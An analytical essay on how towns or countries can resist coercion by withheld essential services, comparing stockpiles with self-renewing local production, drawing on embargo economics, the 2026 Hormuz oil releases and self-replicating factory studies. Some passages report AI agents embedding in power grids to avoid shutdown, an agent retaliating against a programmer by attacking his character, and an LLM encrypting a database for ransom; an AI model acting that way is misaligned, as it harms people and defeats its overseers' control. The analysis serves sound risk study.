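# Finite stockpiles and regenerative capacity as defences against indefinite denial of services

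## What it means to be coerced by withheld services

Service denial is the withholding of something people depend on, such as power, food logistics or payments, to make them comply with a demand. For example, a town of forty thousand people might get its electricity through a substation that an outside company switches remotely. The same company's software doses and pumps the drinking water and schedules the lorries that supply the shops. The council has a contract with the company but no longer employs anyone who has run the waterworks by hand. Without using armed force, the company could threaten to keep the pumps and lorries idle until the council stops inspecting the company's sites and signs over a tract of public land.

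The operator could also be a foreign state, or an AI system pursuing goals its developers never intended. Whoever withholds the service is the *coercer*. A town that sees such a demand coming can broadly either store what it will need or maintain the means of producing it, such as skills, working machinery, local generation, seed and designs that anyone may copy. Either will help for a while. It is harder to say which still helps when the coercer sets no end date and also controls refills and spare parts. Most of the evidence on this comes from embargoes, cyberattacks and industries that lost their skills.

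### Leverage and the outside option

Economists who study coercion between states explain why a target, such as the council, would give in by comparing its position if it complies with its position if it refuses. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) defines power as the ability to get a government or firm to do something it would otherwise not want to do. It locates that power in the target's participation constraint, which means that the target complies only if complying leaves it no worse off than refusing. The target's *outside option* is what it would have after refusing, once the coercer has carried out the threat. *Leverage* is how much the target loses if it refuses, and it limits how much the coercer can demand. If losing water and power would cost the town the equivalent of €50 million, the council will refuse an operator that asks for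 land worth €60 million. Anything that makes life after refusal more bearable reduces the leverage, even if the council never has to use it.

Albert Hirschman, an economist who had escaped Nazi-occupied Europe, described this kind of coercion in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, which he wrote in 1941 and 1942 in response to Germany's economic pressure on its neighbours before the war. He saw a country's dependence as the part of its well-being that its trading partners can take away. Trade makes both sides richer, so each can threaten the other with the loss of those gains. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz in March 2026, recalls Hirschman's "influence effect", in which a dominant state arranges its trade so that a break would hurt its partners more than itself, then threatens a break to extract concessions. But dependence alone does not decide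 the outcome, because a small country may want its freedom more than a large one wants to dominate it, and the large one has many other partners to attend to.

Clayton and colleagues put a formula to the loss. In their model a country makes its final output from many inputs, and a dominant power threatens to cut off the inputs it controls. The country then loses

β/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω)).

Here Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes on the threatened inputs, σ measures how easily one input can replace another, and β, a number between 0 and 1, measures returns to scale. If Ω is 30 per cent and β is 0.9, output falls by about 15 per cent when substitution is fairly easy (σ = 3) and by about 47 per cent when σ is 1.5. The formula no longer applies when σ is 1 or below, because losing any one input then stops production altogether.

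Town services are poor substitutes for one another. Electricity cannot replace drinking water, and a water treatment works cannot run without power. The water bill is a tiny share of what residents spend, so it badly understates what an operator could extract by shutting off the supply. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) offers a better test of exposure. A buyer is exposed if a good is essential, with few substitutes, and its supply is concentrated enough for an adversary to cut. The paper's example is nitrate, which Germany needed for explosives and bought from Chile, the world's main supplier, until the British naval blockade of the First World War stopped the shipments.

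A country cut off from its partners can end up worse off than before it traded, although Hirschman's definition might suggest that it only falls back to that point. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes how each party would fare had the two never met (the no-interaction baseline) from how each fares if bargaining fails (the disagreement point). In its model, the human disagreement point is (1 − δ)b, where b is people's welfare before AI and δ is the fraction of it that they lose when bargaining breaks down. Bargaining guarantees the weaker side only this lower figure, so an agreement can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave people worse off than before AI existed. Mohseni has in mind losses from fighting or from an AI that outbids people for land and energy, but lost skills would have the same effect. The town let its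 waterworks crew go when the software did the job better, so a refusal now would leave it with neither the software nor the crew.

A threat also has to be believable, since withholding hurts the coercer too. A supplier that stops selling must find another buyer or forgo the income. Clayton and colleagues point out that a coercer with many targets may still carry out a threat against one of them at a loss, because the others are watching. The operator could make an example of a town of forty thousand and lose only a small account. Their clearest historical case is the Suez crisis, in which the United States threatened to withdraw its support for Britain's foreign exchange reserves while the pound was under attack. Britain agreed to pull its troops out of the canal zone. This is close to a pure case of coercion by withholding, but the threat was to a currency, and Britain could end it by meeting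 one well-defined demand.

### Three kinds of reserve

A *finite stock*, such as tins of beans in a cupboard, shrinks with use, and its holder can refill it only from outside. *Durable equipment*, such as a hand pump, works for years but wears out and cannot copy itself. *Regenerative capacity* is a reserve that can replace what it uses or loses, using inputs its holder controls. Examples are a potato patch whose gardener keeps back part of each crop to plant again, and a plumber who trains an apprentice before retiring.

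A thing's class depends on how people use it and who controls its inputs. A sack of wheat is a finite stock to a baker and part of a regenerative reserve to a farmer who sows some of it. A diesel generator is durable equipment, but it can't run without a finite stock of fuel.

A reserve can be worth having even if it doesn't restore normal life. The *survival minimum* is the level of a service below which people die or institutions stop working, and it is usually well below ordinary consumption. The town could give up washing cars, watering lawns and most of its showers and still have enough water to live on. The hospital's dialysis unit would reach its own minimum much sooner than the houses around it. Leverage jumps when a service falls below this minimum, because the council is then weighing a tract of land against deaths rather than discomfort and lost money, and almost any demand seems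 acceptable by comparison. The first question about a reserve is therefore whether it can keep a service above the survival minimum, and for how long.

### When normal supply does not return

Ordinary emergency planning assumes that the disruption will end. Households store a few days of bottled water, and hospitals store diesel, because they expect crews to repair the grid and tankers to get through. Disruptions caused by accidents usually do end, including those that involve AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that in December 2025 an AI agent inadvertently deleted and rewrote a computing environment at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. The outage ended because everyone who could restore the service was trying to.

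When a service is denied, the party best able to restore it is the one that stopped it. That party may also control restocking and repair, and it has little reason to hurry. If it does control them, a finite stock will eventually run out, and a coercer who can estimate when need only wait. Durable equipment lasts longer but fails part by part. A pump needs a seal, or a solar installation needs a circuit board or a software licence, and each breakdown is permanent if the replacement has to come from the coercer. Regenerative capacity is the only reserve that might last indefinitely, and only if the holder controls its inputs, because the lack of one outside part or permission can be enough to stop it. A town in this position can't count on its neighbours either, because they may well buy their power and water from the same operator.

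Giving in leaves the town vulnerable to the same threat. Once the council signs over the land, the operator restores the supply but keeps the leverage it had before, and may gain more if the land mattered to the town's defences. A town facing a patient coercer has to be able to keep refusing, rather than just last until the lorries arrive, as it would after a flood.

### How AI enters

The argument so far applies whether or not the operator is a machine. AI matters because it could put many others in the town's position, and because an AI system might itself be the coercer.

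*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case for the spread of dependence. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without them. People steer these systems openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but the systems' need for their participation is a stronger, less visible influence. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks, and soldiers who might refuse an order. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms and governments will need people less and lose much of their reason to keep them content. As a historical parallel, the paper gives the rentier state, a government that lives on oil revenue or similar income and can be less responsive to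 citizens because it does not need their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an economy that earns little from human customers might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that keep people alive. Redistribution is the obvious remedy, but it makes citizens depend on state payments funded by AI profits, so they lose influence over the state and the state gains leverage over them. Firms and governments following their ordinary incentives would be enough to cause all of this, they say, without a deliberate power grab by AI systems.

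*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms proposed in gradual scenarios, including this one. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that dependence could erode human agency but deny that delegation alone amounts to disempowerment, since people may keep real decision rights, institutions able to revise the arrangement, and a replacement for the system. The rentier parallel is also weaker than it first appears. Oil states need their citizens less, but they still need people to staff the police and the ministries, so they don't show what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens at all.

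*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, describes how a town might get into this position without anyone forcing it. Organisations connect AI to their systems because it works. In 2016 Google used a DeepMind AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 per cent, and gains of that kind soon become the baseline. Organisations that check every recommendation fall behind. For example, a trading firm that reviews each trade will earn less than a rival that blindly follows an equally good AI. It then becomes hard to stop using the AI. If a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI and used to save 100 without it, going back would in effect let 100 more people die each week.

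A large-scale shutdown also requires agreement, which MIRI thinks people will not reach in time. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's power for two minutes in tribute, met an outcry, and settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Anyone proposing a deliberate shutdown today would have to defend harm on the scale of the 2003 blackout around New York, which lasted 29 hours, affected some 50 million people and caused as many as 90 deaths. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a similar problem in a hypothetical defence ministry, where an AI logistics system reroutes supplies for six months, until staff can hardly override it without disrupting operations.

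Much of the essay's argument depends on the hospital example, which assumes that the old method is still available and works as well as it did. After ten years without practice, the staff might save fewer than 100 patients a week, and withdrawal would then lose more lives than the essay supposes. A hospital that kept practising the old method would keep the loss at 100 lives and might reduce it as methods improve. The harm from withdrawal therefore depends partly on what people choose to maintain. The essay is also a forecast based on analogies, and it gives no example of an institution that tried to take a service back from an AI and could not.

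Neither argument describes coercion, because a coercer makes a demand and makes the service depend on the answer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who predicts that savvy AI agents will "enmesh themselves in essential functions like power grids" and so become harder to deactivate. This is closer to coercion, but it protects the AI against shutdown without involving a demand. Anyone arguing that AI will use human dependence to extract compliance must also show that the system's goals conflict with people's and that it wants something only they can give. An AI that no longer needs human labour may have little to ask for. Mohseni grants that an AI able to get what it wants without taking anything people have could leave them alone.

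There seems to be no publicly known case of an AI system withholding an essential service for its own ends. The AWS outage was an accident. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיוט התחיל*, a Hebrew-language report from February 2026, describes an AI agent called MJ Rathbun that did put pressure on a person. After a volunteer programmer for Matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected the agent's code, the agent looked into the programmer's online history and published an attack on their character. But the agent could not withhold a service, because it ran nothing the programmer depended on.

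JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the security firm Sysdig identified and that ITPro's *'It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* covered in July 2026, comes closer to coercion by withheld services. A language model took over an organisation's production database, encrypted it and wrote the ransom note. A human had chosen the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the first credentials, so this was a person coercing with an AI tool. The attack was also botched, because the encryption key was essentially random and the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The attacker therefore had nothing to give back in exchange for compliance.

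## How long a finite stock lasts and what it does to the coercer's leverage

The *run-out time* of a finite stock is its size divided by the rate at which people use it. Suppose the town keeps 90,000 litres of diesel for its waterworks generators, and normal pumping uses 3,000 litres a day. The diesel lasts 30 days. If the council bans hosepipes and runs the pumps for only a few hours each morning, it might use 1,000 litres a day, and the diesel would last 90 days.

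Rationing has a limit, because use can't fall below the survival minimum. If pumping enough water to keep people alive takes 750 litres of fuel a day, the tank will last at most 120 days, however strict the council is. Local production would help more than further rationing. If solar panels did half of this pumping, the generators would burn 375 litres a day and the tank would last 240 days. With S for the stock, m for the daily survival minimum and p for daily local production, the stock lasts at most S/(m − p) days. This grows without limit as p approaches m, and even a little local production makes the stock last longer. A *bridging stock* lasts until local production reaches the survival minimum.

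### A stock compared with local production

How much leverage a stock removes depends on how long the denial lasts. The calculation that follows is illustrative, with invented numbers. Let refusal cost the town the same amount in every year that the service is off. Later losses weigh less in the council's decision, partly because it discounts the future at a rate r, here 5 per cent a year, and partly because the denial may be over by then. Let h be the yearly chance rate that the denial ends. With h = 2 it lasts six months on average, and with h = 0 it never ends. A loss t years ahead then has the weight exp(−(r + h)t), and all future losses together come to 1/(r + h) times the yearly loss. A stock that fully replaces the service for T years removes the losses before year T, which make up the share

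1 − exp(−(r + h)T)

of the expected total. Local production that covers 30 per cent of need removes 30 per cent of the loss for as long as the denial lasts, so its share is 30 per cent whatever h is.

| Share of expected loss removed | Denial lasts six months on average (h = 2) | Denial lasts five years on average (h = 0.2) | Denial never ends (h = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day stock | 40% | 6% | 1% |
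| One-year stock | 87% | 22% | 5% |
| Local production of 30% of need | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Stock that would equal this production | 64 days | 17 months | 7.1 years |

The one-year stock prevents more loss when denial is endless than when it is likely to end before the tank is empty, because the town is certain to use all of it. It prevents nearly a full year's loss in the first case and less than half a year's in the second. But the coercer's leverage is the loss that remains, which is about three weeks' worth if denial is usually short and 19 years' worth if it never ends.

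Suppose the expected loss without any reserve is €50 million, whether denials are short or endless. The one-year stock cuts it to about €6 million if denials are short, but only to €47.6 million if they are endless. Local production cuts it to €35 million in both cases. If an operator that will never relent demands land worth €40 million, the council loses less by refusing than by conceding if it has local production, but not if it has only the stock.

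A council seldom knows how long a denial will last. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of a six-month denial and a 10 per cent chance of an endless one. The one-year stock then removes only about 20 per cent of the expected loss, less than the local production does, because the unlikely endless case accounts for more than four fifths of that loss. This favours production even if indefinite denial is improbable. But the comparison leaves out cost, and a tank of diesel may be far cheaper than a plant that meets 30 per cent of need.

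The figures for endless denial also depend heavily on r. A council that cares little about what happens after the next election might discount at 50 per cent a year, and the one-year stock would then seem to remove 39 per cent of an endless loss. The tank and the danger are the same as before, but the council gives little weight to most of the later years. As r approaches zero, the share of an endless loss that any finite stock removes also approaches zero.

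### When losses are not proportional

The calculation assumes that losing half the service does half as much harm as losing all of it. If that were true, nobody would ration. With h = 2, a one-year stock would remove 87 per cent of the expected loss if used at the full rate, but only 49 per cent if used at half the rate for twice as long. People ration because the first litres of water are worth far more to them than the last.

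This can make local production much better or much worse than the table suggests. If 30 per cent of ordinary water use is above the survival minimum, producing that much keeps the whole town alive indefinitely, which is worth far more than 30 per cent of the loss. But producing only 30 per cent of the survival minimum may save nobody, because everyone would get too little if the council shared it equally. A year's stock, by contrast, would keep everyone alive for a year. The council could instead supply 12,000 of the 40,000 residents in full, if it were willing to choose them and the rest had somewhere to go. Some services can't be divided this way either. For example, a treatment works that gets 30 per cent of the power it needs to start may produce no clean water.

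Losses also change over time. People find substitutes, which reduces losses in later years and makes a stock that covers the early years more valuable. Harm can also build up, as when a business that could survive one month of closure fails in the sixth, and some harm, such as deaths, can't be undone by later supply. The rate h can also depend on the target, since a coercer may give up sooner against one that can clearly hold out for years.

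### Using up a reserve when nobody knows the end date

Economists took up the problem after the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74. Bergstrom, Loury and Persson (1985), in *Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves*, addressed how a country should manage a reserve while an embargo threatens it. A stripped-down version shows what is at stake. During an embargo, let p be the value of using one more barrel and p₀ the ordinary price. Anyone who saves the barrel forgoes interest on its value and risks the embargo ending, in which case the barrel is worth only p₀. A good plan makes using a barrel today and saving it for tomorrow equally attractive, so p must rise at the rate

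dp/dt = rp + h(p − p₀).

Consumption falls as p rises, so the ration shrinks as the embargo goes on. If the embargo will probably end soon, the country should use a lot early, because a saved barrel is likely to be worth no more than usual. If the end is far off, it should start with a much smaller ration.

Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year stock is the only supply and that the value of the next barrel doubles whenever use halves. If embargoes last six months on average, the best plan starts at 89 per cent of normal use and falls to 46 per cent after a year. If the embargo never ends, the best plan uses 5 per cent of the remaining stock each year, starting at 5 per cent of normal use. The stock would then never run out in theory, but use would probably be below the survival minimum from the first day. If that minimum is a quarter of normal use, the stock can sustain it for at most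 four years under any schedule.

Some economic models avoid this difficulty by assuming that supply comes back. In *Optimal Strategic Petroleum Reserve Policies*, oil supply switches at random between two levels, and the United States refills its reserve at a fixed rate whenever supply is normal. This is a reasonable way to size a reserve against wars and accidents, but not against a coercer that controls refilling, because supply then returns to normal only when the coercer allows it.

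Later models include ways for the country to replace imports. Bahel (2011), in *Optimal management of strategic reserves of nonrenewable natural resources*, studied an oil importer that faces embargoes of uncertain timing and length and can pay for research into a substitute. The incentive to develop the substitute grows as the reserve runs down. This makes economic sense but is awkward in practice, because the incentive is strongest when the least time remains. Arad and Hillman, in *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage*, considered a country whose own production gets cheaper as it gains experience. Such a country has a reason to start producing before any embargo, even if imports cost less at the time, because it gains experience that a larger stockpile would not provide.

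A reserve can matter even if the coercer never carries out the threat. Crawford, Sobel and Takahashi (1984), in *Bargaining, Strategic Reserves, and International Trade in Exhaustible Resources*, started from the idea that a country's ability to withstand an embargo affects the price it pays for oil. They assumed that competition does not fully determine the price and that nobody can enforce long-term delivery contracts across borders. A buyer with a large reserve then has a better alternative if talks fail, so it can bargain for better terms.

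Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977), in *Stockpiling strategies and cartel prices*, treated stockpiling as a game between a cartel and the nations that buy from it. They found that both sides gained from the stocks in most of the cases they examined, but were less sure about depletable resources such as oil. They also considered buyers that do not fully cooperate. If one country's stock makes an embargo less likely, its neighbours benefit without paying, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to the others.

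### The 2026 oil stock releases

Governments had dealt with that last problem by agreeing on a minimum stock. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrialised countries set up in 1974 after the Arab embargo, requires each of its 32 members to hold oil equal to at least 90 days of net imports (IEA, *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*). The largest test of these reserves began on 28 February 2026, when war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel. Iran attacked commercial ships, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, almost stopped. The flow fell from around 20 million barrels a day before the war to an average of 2.7 million from March to May, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026).

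According to Business Report's *Wealthy nations pledge record oil reserve release to ease surging prices*, Iran wanted the closure to cause enough economic pain worldwide to make the United States and Israel stop their strikes. Iran used force, however, and much of the pain fell on countries that were not fighting.

On 11 March the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels, their largest release ever. Later that month, the IEA (2026) itemised pledges totalling 426 million barrels, including 172.2 million from the United States and 79.8 million from Japan. About 28 million of the total was extra production in Canada and Mexico rather than stored oil. President Emmanuel Macron of France noted that 400 million barrels equalled 20 days of exports through the strait. Members had about 1.2 billion barrels in public reserves, and companies held another 600 million under government obligations,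 according to The Nation Thailand's *IEA approves record 400 million-barrel oil release after Iran war disrupts supply* (2026). Together, these reserves would have replaced the strait's normal flow for 90 days.

Pumps and pipelines limit how much oil a reserve can deliver each day. In May the release was adding 2.5 million barrels a day, roughly a seventh of the flow lost through the strait. Saudi Arabia added more by piping crude overland to Yanbu, a port on the Red Sea, where exports rose from 2 million barrels a day to more than 5 million by early June. The pipeline can keep carrying oil for as long as Saudi Arabia can pump the oil and protect the line.

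In late May the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, warned that markets could enter a "red zone" in July and August unless the strait reopened. The United States and Iran announced an agreement in mid-June and flows picked up, but the agreement soon broke down and the strait effectively closed again in early July. Global public and private stocks fell by 69 million barrels that month. By the end of July they were 410 million barrels below their level at the start of the war, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for August. A government that had used up its stocks in the spring, expecting the war to end by summer, would have had none left for July.

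The release continued after that setback because members still had oil to send. Schuler (2026), in *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*, reported that they had released about 330 million barrels by mid-October, when the IEA agreed to speed up the release of roughly 100 million more. According to the IEA's November report, members had released 349 million barrels and were due to release another 71 million by the end of February 2027, for a total of about 420 million.

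### How much the stocks replaced

These quantities are huge, but the losses were far larger. Shafaq News' *IEA: Hormuz disruptions cut oil supply by 2.8bn barrels* (2026), summarising the IEA's annual outlook, reports that the disruption had removed 2.8 billion barrels of oil from Gulf supplies by November. The 349 million barrels are about an eighth of that. Trend's *IEA forecasts global oil demand rise by 2 million barrels in 2027* (2026) puts the fall in all the stocks the IEA can observe at 462 million barrels by the end of October, which is still only about a sixth of the loss.

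Several other changes made up the rest of the adjustment. The world had been heading for a surplus of 3.7 million barrels a day in 2026, so part of the lost oil would have gone into storage anyway. The United Arab Emirates sent oil through a pipeline to the Gulf of Oman, and tankers passed through the strait with their tracking signals off. American exports of crude and fuel reached a record 13.1 million barrels a day in May. China had been filling its storage tanks for months before the war, and between February and May it cut its crude imports by 40 per cent. Consumers everywhere used less oil, often because they could not afford more.

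The releases helped to lower prices, though by how much is unclear. Brent crude, the international benchmark, peaked in late April at more than 60 per cent above its pre-war level and fell in late May and early June. The IEA attributes the fall to the stock releases, weak demand and the agreement between the United States and Iran. American petrol reached $4.56 a gallon, below its 2022 record of more than $5. The releases more clearly gained time, by filling part of the supply gap in the first months, before other suppliers and routes had fully adjusted.

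Stocks filled the gap less well where they held the wrong product. The American contribution was entirely crude oil, but by autumn the worst shortage was of diesel, because the war had cut the Gulf's exports of refined fuel and attacks on Russian refineries had reduced supply from Russia. More crude can't relieve a diesel shortage if refineries can't process enough of it. Diesel passed $200 a barrel while crude traded at less than half that price. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reports that the IEA is counting on emergency diesel to fill the gap until refining recovers. Nearly all of the 15 million barrels of diesel still to come belong to the French and German governments.

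### The American reserve and its floor

A simple run-out time can be misleading because withdrawal rates change. The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve fell from 415.4 million barrels of crude in mid-March to 293.4 million in mid-August, according to Anadolu (2026). The government withdrew 39.4 million barrels in May, 33 million in June and 17.4 million in July. The August stock would have lasted a little over seven months at the May rate and nearly 17 months at the July rate.

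By late November the reserve was down to 270.5 million barrels, about the lowest since weekly records began in 1982, according to Scripps News' *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982*. It had lost 3 million barrels in a week. Analysts expect the level to fall to about 240 million barrels, and many suspect that the reserve is already at or near the minimum it needs to operate without damaging the caverns. If 240 million is the floor, the usable oil would last about ten weeks at that rate, compared with about 90 weeks if the whole reserve could be drained. The last of it would also come out more slowly, which the oil analyst Andy Lipow compares to pouring from a nearly empty milk carton.

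The reserve was well below capacity before the war began. The Biden administration had drawn heavily on it after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and over about a decade both parties had sold oil from it to raise money for other purposes. Al Bayan's *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟* (2026), an analysis in a Dubai newspaper, reports that the October acceleration of the 2026 releases followed pressure from the Trump administration to lower fuel prices before the midterm elections. This pressure reflects the same high discount rate as the impatient council's. A reserve that is easy to release in an emergency is also easy to use for something else, so a town that relies on its diesel tank needs every future council to save the fuel for emergencies.

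The United States also publishes the level of its reserve every week. This reassures buyers and may deter a coercer while the reserve is full. Once the reserve is low, a patient coercer can use the same figures to work out how long to wait.

### Refilling from an open market

The oil market was recovering by November, although the war had not ended and attacks on tankers continued. Brent was at about $96 a barrel, and the IEA expected supply to exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover, says IEA* (2026). Observed stocks rose by 52 million barrels in October, the first increase since June. The increase was all at sea, where oil in transit grew by 86 million barrels, while stocks on land kept falling, to their lowest level since at least 2016.

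Governments now expect to refill their reserves, and the United States planned most of its release on that basis. The Department of Energy lent much of the oil to companies, which must return more than they took. For the first 45.2 million barrels, they are due to return 55 million, or 22 per cent extra, between November 2026 and September 2028. The companies could promise this because they expect to be able to buy the oil. The IEA forecasts a surplus of about 3.8 million barrels a day in 2027, and refilling would absorb part of it.

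Even with willing sellers, refilling can be slow. The United States began filling its oil reserve in 1977 and took more than 30 years to finish, according to Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026). Earlier emergencies barely reduced it because they were short or small. The government sold about 17 million barrels during the 1991 Gulf War and 11 million after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

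A target is much worse off if the coercer controls all refilling. Iran could obstruct one route, but it could not stop Texas, Brazil or Kazakhstan from selling oil. From March to September, world supply was about 8 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, a shortfall of 7 or 8 per cent. A stock equal to 90 days of total use would last about three and a half years if it had to cover a 7 per cent shortfall, but only 90 days if supply stopped completely. The town's operator could stop supply completely, since the town has no other water main. A country under a fuel blockade, as Cuba has been, is closer to the town's position than Japan or Germany was in 2026.

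The closure was also hurting Iran, because the United States was blockading its oil exports, and many governments had strong reasons to get the strait open. The chance of the disruption ending was never close to zero, so members could release oil in the reasonable hope of outlasting it. By contrast, a company that has cut off one small customer might lose almost nothing by waiting. If the company also controls the diesel deliveries, the council can't borrow fuel and promise to return more later, because only the company could supply the fuel it would have to return.

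## What a reserve needs in order to reproduce itself

A reserve that refilled itself would free the council from the operator's deliveries. Many apparent examples still depend on outside supplies, such as a workshop that can rebuild the town's pumps but can't make the bearings. Such a workshop lacks full *closure*, the term in the theory of self-reproducing machines for the share of its own inputs that a production system can make.

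### Closure of matter, energy and information

The mathematician John von Neumann began that theory in the 1940s with an imaginary machine in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks up parts one by one, throws back any that its instruction tape doesn't call for, joins the rest into a copy of itself and then copies the tape. The logic is sound, but the machine doesn't have to make any of the parts. In an extreme case, a robot could "reproduce" by pushing a fuse into another robot that was complete except for the fuse.

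Whether something can reproduce itself therefore depends on what its surroundings supply. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), describes a self-copying factory on the Moon. This 100-ton "seed" factory would make its own weight in new machinery each year from lunar soil and sunlight. The test for closure is whether the factory can make every one of its parts, since otherwise it can't fully copy itself.

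The team divided the problem into three kinds of closure. A system has matter closure if it can obtain and shape every material it consists of, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form for the work, and information closure if it can direct the whole process itself. A lunar factory steered from Earth would lack information closure. In the town, a workshop might cast and machine every piece of a pump from local scrap and still lack energy closure, if its furnace burns the operator's gas. It would lack information closure if the pump's controller needed a licence code from the operator, or if nobody in town knew how to set the machine up.

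When a system starts making something it used to import, it tends to need more of something else. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) estimated that a space settlement of 1,000 people would need an average of 11.8 megawatts of electricity if it imported its replacement equipment, and 19.5 megawatts if it made the equipment itself. New machines also add to the list of parts. If the workshop buys a lathe to make bearings, it must also be able to make the lathe's parts. The NASA team worked out when this chain ends. Suppose a system starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average k new kinds. The total is then 1,000/(1 − k), which is 2,000 if k is 0.5 and 10,000 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible.

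A more capable system can start from simpler inputs, such as ore instead of finished metal, but it also has more parts to reproduce. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) calls this trade-off the basic difficulty of the field. An industrial economy can reproduce itself, since its factories together can build more factories. But the NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient economy could be, and a town of forty thousand is almost certainly too small to make everything in a modern pump.

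Owning the whole supply chain isn't enough either. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives Henry Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit as a case of nearly complete closure. Its ore and timber came from Ford's land in Michigan, its coal from his fields in West Virginia and Kentucky, and its rubber from his plantations in Brazil. This closure was for making cars, which is easier than building another River Rouge. Anyone able to stop ships from Brazil could also have cut off the rubber, even though Ford owned the plantations.

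### Why high closure is still not full closure

Studies from around 1980 found that manufacturing in space could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. Freitas and Merkle explain the name by analogy with vitamin C. Most other vertebrates make their own, but people can reproduce only if they get it from outside.

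For a lunar factory, stopping at 96 per cent closure is sensible, because it cuts the cargo from Earth to a twenty-fifth. Closing the last few per cent would also require processing much more lunar soil. The NASA team estimated that a factory would need to process only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of useful output to get past 90 per cent closure in all three of the material mixes it considered. Full closure would take 2,984 kilograms for a factory using the 84 chemical elements of American industry, but only 45 kilograms for a simpler one using 18. The team therefore suggested importing the last 5 to 10 per cent where possible, and otherwise designing the factory around whatever was abundant on site.

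Importing the rest works only if Earth keeps sending it. A coercer needs to block only one essential input, not 96 per cent of them or even 4 per cent. A *hidden input* is an outside part, material or permission without which a seemingly self-renewing reserve stops. Because such an input may weigh only a few grams, a percentage by weight is a poor guide to how the town would fare.

If a town has 100 pumps that each last ten years, and their ages are evenly spread, ten wear out each year. The town's workshop builds ten replacements a year, but each needs one part that the town can't make. With 50 of these parts in store, the workshop can build only 50 replacements, even if it can make everything else. Replacement stops after five years. The fleet then shrinks by ten pumps a year, and the last one fails in year 15. If the town needs at least 60 pumps to survive, it reaches that minimum after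 nine years.

Turyshev writes the same problem as two balances. A stock changes by what people produce and import, minus what they lose or use up. Equipment changes by what they add, minus what wears out. If the workshop adds P machines a year and a fraction δ of the fleet wears out each year, the fleet settles at P/δ. For example, adding ten pumps a year while a tenth of them wear out sustains a fleet of 100. When the part runs out, P drops to zero, and eventually the fleet does too. The settlement can last only until the first indispensable item runs out, and a surplus of steel can't make up for a missing sensor.

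The town has several ways to put off that day. If mechanics can salvage the part from eight of every ten worn-out pumps, they take only two a year from the store, which then lasts 25 years. Suppose instead that the workshop can make a cruder version of the part, but a pump fitted with it lasts five years rather than ten. Ten replacements a year would then sustain 50 pumps indefinitely, which is below the survival minimum of 60. Twelve a year would reach that minimum, so a worse machine with full closure can be the better reserve.

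Vitamin parts are also often small enough to store in large numbers. Freitas and Merkle note that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips, so any small production system will probably have to import them. Even 3D printers that print many of their own parts use imported chips. But a few ounces of chips fit in a drawer. If the town stored 500 of the missing parts instead of 50, the workshop could keep all 100 pumps running for another 50 years, and the parts would take up much less space than 50 years' worth of diesel. Storing parts works only if the council knows which part it will need, and the part doesn't deteriorate or need renewed permission from the coercer.

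Finding hidden inputs takes a systematic search. The NASA team proposed checking eleven functions of the factory, including mining, machining, transport, storage, repair and the inspection of finished parts. For each one, designers would ask whether the factory could do it at all, do enough of it, and do it fast enough. They would then add machines to fill the gaps and repeat the check. The team found the procedure cumbersome, and nobody has used it to build a lunar factory. A simpler test for the town would be to run the workshop for a year without deliveries and see what stops working.

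### Growing from a small start

Local production may have full closure and still be too small when the denial begins. The town then needs a bridging stock, and its size depends on where production starts and how fast it grows. If the survival minimum is 100 units a year, and local output starts at 10 units a year and doubles every year, output takes about 3.3 years to reach the minimum. People need 332 units in that time and local production supplies about 130, so the stock must supply the other 202, or about two years' minimum use.

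With a start at 1 unit, the wait is about 6.6 years. People then need 664 units and production supplies only 143, most of it near the end. The stock has to cover about 5.2 years' minimum use. In general, for a survival minimum m, a starting output p₀ and a continuous growth rate g, the stock needed, in years of minimum use, is

[ln(m/p₀) − (1 − p₀/m)]/g.

For output that doubles yearly, g is ln 2, or about 0.69.

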